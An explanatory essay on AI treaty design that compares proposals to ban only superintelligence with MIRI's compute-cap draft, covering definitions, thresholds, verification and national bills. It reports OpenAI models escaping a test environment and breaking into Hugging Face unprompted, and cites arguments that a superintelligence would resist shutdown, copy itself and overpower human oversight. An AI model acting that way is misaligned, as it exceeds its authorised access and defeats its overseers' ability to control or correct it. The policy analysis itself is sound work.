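# Whether an AI treaty can cover only superintelligent systems whose alignment cannot be verified

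## The proposed category and its two tests

Proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence differ in how much AI they would restrict. The narrowest would restrict only superintelligence whose alignment nobody has verified. Superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) means AI that exceeds human cognitive ability in all or nearly all domains. Definitions differ on whether it must do so in every domain, and by how much. A system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend.

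Suppose such a treaty is in force and a state is about to train a model larger than any before it. Before the run starts, the state's officials need to know whether the treaty allows it, and so do the other parties, who must decide whether to protest. The answer depends on two facts about a model that does not exist yet: how capable it will be and whether it will be aligned.

"Verification" has two meanings here. Verifying alignment means showing, to a standard others accept, that a given system is aligned. Verifying compliance means checking that a state keeps its treaty obligations. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre is verifying compliance, but learns nothing about how the model inside would behave. A laboratory's safety team might verify alignment to its own satisfaction without a foreign inspector entering the building.

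*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists three abilities that safe development of advanced AI depends on: safety progress (developing new levels of capability safely), risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting the danger) and capability restraint (holding development back when safety requires it). Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself. Any treaty of this kind is a means of capability restraint. A narrow treaty also makes restraint depend on the other two abilities, because officials need risk evaluation to judge whether a planned model will cross the capability threshold, and no model will ever pass the alignment test without safety progress.

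In September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order under which the White House will use "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Nautilus reported in *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Researchers use the word much more narrowly, as Scripps News noted in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A diplomatic text on "super intelligence" may therefore concern any kind of AI.

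### Four combinations

A narrow treaty makes a system unlawful only if its capability is above the threshold and its alignment is unverified. These two tests produce four possible cases.

| | Alignment verified | Alignment not verified |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability below the threshold** | Lawful | Lawful |
| **Capability above the threshold** | Lawful | Unlawful |

A system short of superintelligence worries nobody if its alignment is verified. Today's models are a harder case because theirs is not. They are also not yet superintelligent. OpenAI, which develops some of the most capable ones, still wrote of superintelligence as something to "look ahead to" in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. Yet in July 2026 a combination of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as Mondaq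 recounts in *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. A narrow treaty would not have covered those models. Its supporters accept this gap in exchange for a ban that states might sign. Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that his proposed ban is "not about AI in general", and he calls AI in general vital for defence, science and the economy.

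The treaty would permit a superintelligence with verified alignment. Alignment, as defined above, is alignment with somebody, so a superintelligence that reliably did whatever one government intended would pass the test. Rival governments would have good reason to fear it more than an unreliable one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a long halt, warns in its draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), that an aligned superintelligence might give its owner unrivalled economic, military or technological power. OpenAI, which starts from a very different position, also wants "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Negotiators could try to repair the test by requiring alignment with the interests of humanity at large,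 but they would then have to agree on what those interests are, which no laboratory measurement can settle.

If no system can yet pass the alignment test, every system above the threshold falls into the same cell of the table, and the treaty prohibits exactly what a plain capability ban would. Scher and colleagues believe that none can, and write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI to human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". If they are right, the treaty's supporters will have to defend it as a capability ban when it is signed. The alignment test might still do some good, because it sets out how the ban could end and gives laboratories a reason to work on verification.

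If systems can pass and each state certifies its own, a government that wants to train a superintelligence can declare that its alignment tests are complete and satisfactory. No other party would have the right to examine the model or the tests, so none could contest the declaration, and training would go ahead. The treaty would therefore restrain only states that would have held back anyway.

The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement between the US government and the heads of six companies, has this weakness at the domestic level. Nautilus cites two legal specialists on the accord. Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney objected that the firms may define safety on their own terms, and Luiza Jarovsky noted that the text doesn't define "alignment" or propose a way to measure it. A government under the same kind of clause would have even less to fear than the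 companies do, because no higher authority could later turn the clause into law.

The remedy is to let other parties check the certificate, but this makes inspection harder. Inspectors can verify compliance with a plain capability ban by looking at chips, power and training runs. With an alignment exemption, they must also judge whether another state's proof of alignment is sound, which is an unsolved scientific problem and may require them to look closely at a rival's most valuable model.

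### "Not yet verified" and "impossible to verify"

The phrase "superintelligent systems whose alignment cannot be verified" has two readings, and they put the burden of proof on opposite sides.

On one reading, the treaty covers systems whose alignment nobody has verified *yet*. The developer, or the state behind it, must then produce the evidence, and the run may not start if that evidence is missing or inconclusive. On the other reading, the treaty covers systems whose alignment is *impossible* to verify. A state that objects to a run must then show that no method could verify the system's alignment, including methods nobody has thought of. This is nearly impossible to show, and without it the run may go ahead. A state that hoped to sign the treaty and carry on as before would therefore push for the second reading.

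Advocates of a prohibition have mostly chosen the first. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a ban "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, as well as strong public support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted those words in a draft bill on data centres. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of Britain's upper house, took up the same condition in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (February 2026).

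These texts also differ from the two-test treaty in how restrictions would end. The open letter makes consensus about the whole enterprise a condition for ending the ban, rather than offering permission to one model at a time. Scher and colleagues' possible conditions for lifting restrictions likewise include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work. The bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 has no such conditions for ending its ban. Sanders and Casar mention no alignment test in their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes the prohibition as permanent.

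A practical reason to judge the field before the model is that no system exists to examine before training. A state seeking permission to train one could offer evidence only about its method. It could argue that earlier models built the same way turned out to be aligned, and that this result should carry over to a more capable model. The second claim is disputed, and because it is a general scientific claim, a body of experts can assess it better than an inspector reviewing a single application.

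### What the law forbids and what inspectors check

A treaty of this kind needs a legal definition of what is unlawful and an operational trigger, meaning a measurable event that makes inspectors act. British road law has both. It is an offence to drive while unfit through drink, and a separate offence to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood. The first rule expresses the law's purpose, and the second gives police something to measure at the roadside, although it also covers some people who could have driven safely.

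For AI, the usual trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure.

Proponents of the treaty idea have mostly tried to join the two layers. Most later authors start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom wanted to reason about what such an intellect might do, so he did not need a number that an inspector could measure.

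*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written while Miotti was at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a treaty that already contained most of the parts later authors rearranged. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human-level performance in "most or all domains". Article II requires states to prohibit superintelligence, human-level AI and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems, for both civilian and military purposes. It also sets two compute thresholds. Nobody may develop, possess or use a system above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). For systems between the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers must show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. States must report their large concentrations of advanced chips and prepare plans to halt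 a run before it crosses the Moratorium Threshold or immediately afterwards.

In this draft the compute trigger is itself a prohibition, and it can both ban systems that are not superintelligent and miss ones that are. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that nobody considers superintelligent, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times Miotti's cap. A superintelligence trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP would violate the general ban, but monitoring compute would not reveal it.

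Miotti expected the second gap to widen. He calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies" and has the parties review them at least once a year, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute required has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took 27 times as much compute. Miotti also counts only 32-bit operations, so on a literal reading a laboratory that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could stay under the cap at any scale.

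Under his proposal, an international agency may lift the moratorium if there is "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence can be built and deployed safely. The open letter later put the burden of proof in the same place. However, the agency would also carry out research on highly powerful systems, so it would be judging the results of its own research.

The texts of 2025 and 2026 link definition to trigger in different ways. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill before the US Senate that September, would create a federal programme to test advanced systems, with no treaty attached, according to LegisTrack's summary. MIRI's draft followed in November and set its own compute thresholds. Its Article I, as printed on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, widens the legal definition. It bars states from developing superintelligence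 and also from activities that "materially advance toward ASI", on the ground that nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it.

Two national bills on superintelligence appeared in September 2026. ControlAI drafted the British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. According to Mondaq, it defines superintelligence by its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities of the United Kingdom, causing serious damage to national security. Its trigger is "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system, which the government would monitor and restrict. The American bill bans superintelligence by capability and, as The Standard reports in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, separately pauses work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until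 a new federal department has written safety rules. The department's head would adjust that threshold every year. The threshold applies only to the temporary pause and isn't meant to define superintelligence, so the permanent ban would depend on the department's own monitoring of what models can do. Both bills would also commit their governments to seek an international prohibition, but neither is likely to become law.

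Miotti earlier proposed a cap that would have stopped DeepSeek-R1. He now asks for a ban on superintelligence alone, which he describes as swarms of autonomous systems able to outcompete humanity "and which no human can control". This description makes the second test part of the first. A system that people could control would not count as superintelligence, so the treaty would need no separate clause on alignment, but somebody would still have to establish whether people could control it.

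There are four positions in the debate. One group, which now includes Miotti, would ban only superintelligence. MIRI and its allies would start the ban far below superintelligence, because they doubt that anyone could stop in time if the limit were higher. A third group would raise the limits in stages as developers demonstrate safety, and a fourth rejects superintelligence as a treaty category. They disagree about whether lawyers can define "smarter than humans in every domain", whether anyone can measure the threshold before a model crosses it, whether anyone can verify that a system is aligned, and whether states could agree on the threshold and trust each other to respect it.

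## The case for banning superintelligence and nothing else

Supporters of a narrow ban believe AI could end humanity only if it became able to overpower people. Alex Sobel describes such a system in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He writes that if a company built it with anything like today's methods, it would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. He says no country could own it like a weapon, and that it would be "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else.

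Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, draws the same contrast with nuclear weapons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. A bomb can't improve itself or refuse to be switched off. Browne also recalls that before the first atomic test, some physicists feared it might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the chance was extraordinarily small and went ahead. He argues that AI scientists can offer no such reassurance and see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people.

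On this view, slower development only postpones the danger. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI in September 2026, Miotti answered that a slowdown "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That is too strong, because extra years might let researchers learn how to control a superintelligence, and many of his allies would lift the ban if that happened. But a slowdown can end before anyone succeeds, whereas a ban would still be in place.

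AI could also kill a great many people without being superintelligent. In the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders and Casar themselves warn that AI might help somebody develop biological weapons that kill tens of millions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience at Westminster that there was a serious chance of a "Chernobyl-sized" disaster, such as coordinated sabotage of power grids or financial systems, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. A ban on superintelligence alone would not prevent either. Russell ranks such a disaster well below an irreversible loss of human control, which is the danger the ban is meant to prevent.

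The ban would leave those dangers to other laws, but it would also allow most of what people want from AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, says that people want AI tools for science and medicine, but companies are racing to build AI designed to replace people. If AI tools can deliver the expected cures and economic growth, a ban would give up only the benefits that superintelligence alone could have added, and nobody knows how large those are.

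### What it asks of states

Supporters also argue that governments could agree to this ban more easily than to any other. Browne writes that "no state has an interest" in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, since it would strip every state of its sovereignty. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then gather a coalition.

Lord Hunt asked in the House of Lords on 29 January 2026 what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In an essay the following month, he pointed to treaties that states had reached in hard times, including a nuclear agreement of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of the world's nations have ratified. These precedents fit imperfectly because they concerned weapons that states already had and inspectors could count. A ban on superintelligence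 would not require states to give up anything they have, which should make it easier to sign but would also leave inspectors with nothing to count.

Hunt is less sure than Browne about what states want. He accepts that the major military powers have "a clear incentive" to use superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, but argues that they would risk losing control of armed forces in which AI is increasingly embedded. Both arguments therefore depend on governments believing that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that thought its own laboratories were close to solving alignment would still have the incentive Hunt describes, and reason to see the ban as an obstacle.

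Miotti's plan partly allows for this. He would begin with bilateral agreements, backed by "credible deterrence" and verified through the West's control over advanced chips. He does not want a global regulator. Member states would give up only superintelligence, but states outside the coalition would bear a much heavier burden because they would face deterrence over a treaty they had not signed.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

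The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support going ahead. Its preface describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

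The institute released it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It soon had more than 50,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The total has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

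The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names many of the first signatories. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Russell signed, as did five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed, though they seldom share a platform. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry.

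A poll that the institute released with the Statement found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5 per cent who supported the current unregulated development. That 95 per cent would include people with no opinion and people who only want some regulation, so the 64 per cent is a better measure of support for the Statement.

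The two conditions make "alignment unverified" a rule for when the ban can end, rather than a fact about one model. If research fails or its results are ambiguous, the ban continues. It also continues if one laboratory convinces itself that it has solved alignment, because the laboratory must persuade scientists elsewhere, including those at its competitors. Even if those scientists agree, the public could refuse to lift the ban.

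Public consent is a separate condition from alignment because people could reject even an aligned superintelligence on account of whom it obeyed, which no alignment test can settle. In a treaty, though, it is unclear whose consent would count, since Chinese and American opinion might differ. The Statement doesn't specify who would measure opinion in either country, or who would declare that a scientific consensus exists. Its wording, "not lifted before", also doesn't oblige anyone to lift the ban once both conditions are met.

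The signatories disagree about whether superintelligence should ever be built. Russell says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio talks of advancing safely toward superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry calls it "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks it completely unnecessary. All of them could sign because the statement sets out what must happen before anyone builds a superintelligence but leaves open whether anyone ever should. A treaty drafter would have to decide, and the two national bills of September 2026 both contain a ban with no built-in end.

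### Sobel's bill

ControlAI published its text of the British bill on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel introduced the bill the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for their own bills. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists the motion as "Artificial superintelligence".

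ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence by its ability to overcome or get round the "relevant human authorities", which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill never compares machines with human intelligence, and a system can meet its definition without having done any damage. Sobel's definition differs from the bill's by one word.

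Developing such a system, or facilitating its development, would be an offence if done intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. So would intentionally deploying or operating one. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it carried on. The court would also confiscate the model, training data and hardware, and would normally have to order their destruction. The prohibition would bind the Crown, so the British government could not build a superintelligence either.

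Under the draft law from Miotti's organisation, a laboratory could prove to every scientist's satisfaction that its superintelligence was aligned and still be guilty. A developer charged with intentional development cannot defend itself by showing that it hoped to do good or followed a voluntary safety code. In judging recklessness, a court may give credit for extra precautions that aim to *prevent* a superintelligence, but not for those that aim to manage its risks. Miotti's essay defines superintelligence as something "which no human can control", but the draft law leaves that condition out, so it would also cover a controllable system. The draft also omits the Statement's two conditions, so Parliament would have to repeal the Act if scientists and the public did come to agree.

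The home secretary would have a duty to seek an international agreement whose main purpose is a worldwide prohibition. Under the draft, the agreement should include inspection arrangements and measures to induce other states to join. The home secretary would also have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months and report to Parliament every year, starting with the government's negotiating objectives. Sobel concedes that his bill may not deliver an agreement on its own.

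The government opposes the bill. It has said that a ban is not the "right approach" but that it is exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ask for his support. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and they wanted Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a treaty (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Commons scheduled the second reading for 13 November 2026.

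ControlAI says it is also working with legislators outside the UK on similar bans, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### The American bill

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, changing the definition of superintelligence in between. The summary they released first defined a superintelligent system as one that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so.

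OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. If he was right, the first definition would arguably have banned a model already on sale.

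*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the later text covers a system that *beats* human cognitive performance in *most* domains or tasks. The text also keeps a separate test, which covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders himself combines the two ideas when he describes superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and able to operate "beyond our control". His bill requires only one of them, so it would ban a system that outperformed people at most tasks even if it obeyed them perfectly.

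Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. The bill would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev.

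The bill goes further than banning superintelligence, because it would also temporarily pause advanced AI. The pause would end once the department had staff and rules, and any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a federal charter. Miotti prefers a narrower law. He says ControlAI has shared its own American draft with congressional offices of both parties, and that the draft would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue, including for defence.

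Some employees of the leading laboratories support the Sanders-Casar bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that a ban on developing superintelligence would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". His view is closer to the Statement's position than to a permanent ban. The Los Angeles Times describes the bill as a sign of where progressive Democrats stand before the 2026 and 2028 elections.

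### Crossing the line by accident

Suppose a developer does not want to build a superintelligence. It trains a series of lawful models, each somewhat better than the last, until one is far more capable than anybody expected. A law that banned only the finished superintelligence would have given officials no reason to intervene earlier. By Sobel's own account, the new system would then resist being switched off, and imprisoning its makers would not help.

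ControlAI's answer is to regulate the steps that lead to superintelligence as well. Under its draft, ministers would monitor who buys large amounts of computing power. They would also designate as "precursor skills" the abilities to attack computer systems, manipulate people, acquire money and develop dangerous technologies without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for instance by filtering training data and not rewarding the skills in training. The draft would also make it a crime to work towards automating AI research, with the same penalties as for superintelligence itself, because AI that does its own research could lead to superintelligence sooner.

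If one of these skills approached a level that posed a material risk to national security, a minister could order the developer to stop for up to six months, even if it had broken no rules, and could renew the order. Ministers would also have to set up a scheme that lets careful developers report an accident without fear of prosecution. Under the American bill, the department would instead monitor advanced models for dangerous capabilities throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of any it found.

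These powers largely meet the objection, but they also cover systems well short of superintelligence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being told to, which fits the draft's description of the first precursor skill. On a plain reading, a developer that deliberately made its next model materially better at this would commit the main offence, even if it only wanted to test its customers' defences. If the improvement was unintended, the law would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence, and the developer's guilt would depend on how much care it had taken.

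Developers also can't easily separate these skills from useful ones. A model that gets better at writing software will probably get better at attacking it. The British draft therefore requires rules for harmless abilities that are likely to carry over into dangerous ones, and those rules could cover much of the work on general-purpose models. The draft would also affect military AI, because its precursor skills include designing weapons independently and its restrictions bind the Crown. Miotti's promise that defence work could continue was about the American draft, and would be hard to keep under the British one.

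The treaty that the British bill tells ministers to seek would also cover precursors to superintelligence. ControlAI's version of a ban on superintelligence "and nothing else" would therefore restrict some AI that is not superintelligent. It would still be narrower than a limit on all large training runs, because a company could keep building powerful models if it found a way to build them without the listed skills.

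A developer might also obey every rule and still build superintelligence. The draft requires precautions that give "a reasonable degree of assurance", a modest standard for a danger that the draft's supporters compare with nuclear war. Sobel has proposed a further safeguard, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes as a last-resort power to order data centres to shut down in an emergency. He admits that it has limits, and the government has rejected it. Any emergency power also depends on somebody noticing the emergency in time, and in July OpenAI's staff did not know at first what their own agents were doing.

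## The case for a ban that starts far below superintelligence

MIRI wants to prevent the same thing as ControlAI but doubts that a ban starting at superintelligence can work. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, would have preferred to limit models by what they can do. They chose other limits because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A developer might therefore build a superintelligence by accident, and tests on the finished model would come too late.

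That is why Article I of their draft also bans activities that "materially advance toward ASI". The drafters contrast this with an existing protocol on laser weapons designed to blind, which isn't meant to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. They think a treaty on superintelligence must also prevent accidental creation, since a single accident could kill everyone.

"Materially advance" is vague, and almost any progress in AI might count. The draft addresses this with a legal presumption that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. A company that trained an oversized translation model would fall under the ban whatever its intent. Inspectors would need to measure only the size of the training run, so how much AI the treaty restricts depends largely on where the limits are set.

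### The limits on training

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gives a sense of scale. Common estimates put its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Training compute | Rule above this level | Share of GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers need permission and accept monitoring | 1/2,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of an existing model | 1/200 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training of new models | 1/20 |

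The cap on new models is a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which went on sale in early 2023. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 30 models had done so by 2025. The draft would make it illegal to repeat any of those training runs.

Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained below that level with 2025 algorithms to be safe, and because it leaves a margin for better algorithms. The cap was slightly below the training compute of strong models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Arms control treaties have also set limits below what states already had. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

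The cap wouldn't return AI to the level of early 2023. If efficiency triples each year, as the drafters estimate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match GPT-4 a little under three years after GPT-4's release.

Developers could still train new models using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but only with permission. They would have to show their code, their data and an estimate of the compute to the Coalition Technical Body, an agency the treaty would create. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the agency could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

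The lower limit is set at 10²² FLOP because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless, and because a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed it by accident. By monitoring training runs above it, the agency would learn how capable models of a given size were becoming and whether the limits should move.

The draft also closes the 8-bit loophole in Miotti's 2023 proposal by counting either the 16-bit equivalent of the operations or the raw total, whichever is higher.

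### Existing models and small clusters

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft doesn't require anyone to delete these models, and companies could keep selling access to them. The drafters see no alternative for many of the models, because the developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and anyone may have a copy.

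The draft restricts further training of models that predate the treaty. It treats all such training as post-training, the stage at which a developer refines a model after its main training, and bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. A company could adapt an old model to a new use but not turn it into a much more capable one. The draft doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together, so a developer might try to split a large run into several smaller ones. The developer would still need the inspectors' approval for each run above 10²² FLOP.

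The draft is this lenient because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that merely running the models of the day would do little to bring superintelligence closer. They warned that once that changed, a treaty would have to control use as well as training. If states signed the draft now, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face would count as existing models, so they could stay in use despite the limits on training.

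The draft also limits hardware outside monitored facilities. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, or the equivalent computing power in other chips, without supervision. Owners of a larger cluster would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors could enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

The figure of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They would need 40 years to match GPT-4's training compute. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore complete a run that required permission without being caught, but a run that the treaty bans outright would be impractical.

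A lower limit would give more protection, but inspectors might struggle to find clusters of under 100 chips, and smaller clusters are even harder to find. The drafters accept that the limit may have to fall to eight chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the book mentions half the current limit as clearly safe. Both versions of the treaty describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

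### The limits on research

A cap on compute would not hold for long if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less. Article VIII of the November draft therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or cut the compute it needs
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits
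- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The agency would classify each restricted project as controlled or prohibited. The researchers' government would monitor a controlled project. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances than gradual ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like it might make the cap useless with little warning. Researchers might also find an alternative to deep learning that needs far less hardware, and a treaty that relies on counting chips could not contain it.

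Governments could enforce these rules by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff in total, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

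The treaty text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further than the November draft. It restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, even one that only makes them cheaper to use. The November draft restricts such work only if it would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

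### Changing the limits and ending the halt

The agency would propose changes to the compute limits, the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research. If waiting would create a security risk, its director-general could impose a change at once, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need the approval of an Executive Council whose first members, the United States and China, could each veto it.

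Scher and colleagues argue that this need for consensus protects the treaty from pressure to relax it. It would also make the limits hard to tighten. If a new algorithm made runs below 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous and one of the two governments disagreed, the old cap would return after a month. Under the version on the book's website, a council of 15 would decide most matters by majority, so neither power could block a change alone. That might keep the limits up to date, but both governments would have to accept rules even when they had voted against them.

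The agreement would have no end date, and its articles set no conditions for ending the halt. The accompanying paper suggests some. Besides a proven science of alignment, these include strong controls against misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. Leaders could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. The drafters expect that meeting these conditions could take decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but doubt it would be long enough.

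None of these conditions would be legally binding. The halt would end when the Executive Council amended the agreement, so the United States and China could end it together at any time. Other parties could only make recommendations.

A government also could not easily leave the treaty and start again on its own. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then worked towards superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

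### Testing the argument

The case for these rules has five steps:

1. Superintelligence built with current methods might well kill everyone, and nobody could undo the mistake.
2. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce it.
3. Developers must therefore stop well below any level at which it might appear.
4. Only a worldwide treaty can make them stop, and states need to adopt it soon.
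5. The safety gained is worth more than the benefits given up.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, analysed the book's version of the argument in August 2026. They work in AI governance and safety engineering, and they treated the book as if it were a safety case, a structured argument that engineers use to justify a decision about a dangerous system. They divided its account of the danger into four claims, all of which must be true:

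- developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques
- it would not be aligned with human survival
- it could overpower human oversight
- the first lethal failure would be final

The paper points out that a decision to sign the treaty depends on two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that states must enact it now. It finds that the book argues these "far less fully". The paper mainly tests a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a risk, and it uses a simplified reading of the book, so its findings are not a verdict on whether the book's argument is right. But they do show that a reader could accept everything the book says about the danger and still decline to sign because they doubt one of these two claims.

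The case for MIRI's draft doesn't require extinction to be as likely as the book's title suggests. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance would justify the halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, while the majority put it lower. Assuming only a 10 per cent chance makes the claim about danger easier to accept, but it also makes it harder to show that the halt is worth its own costs and dangers.

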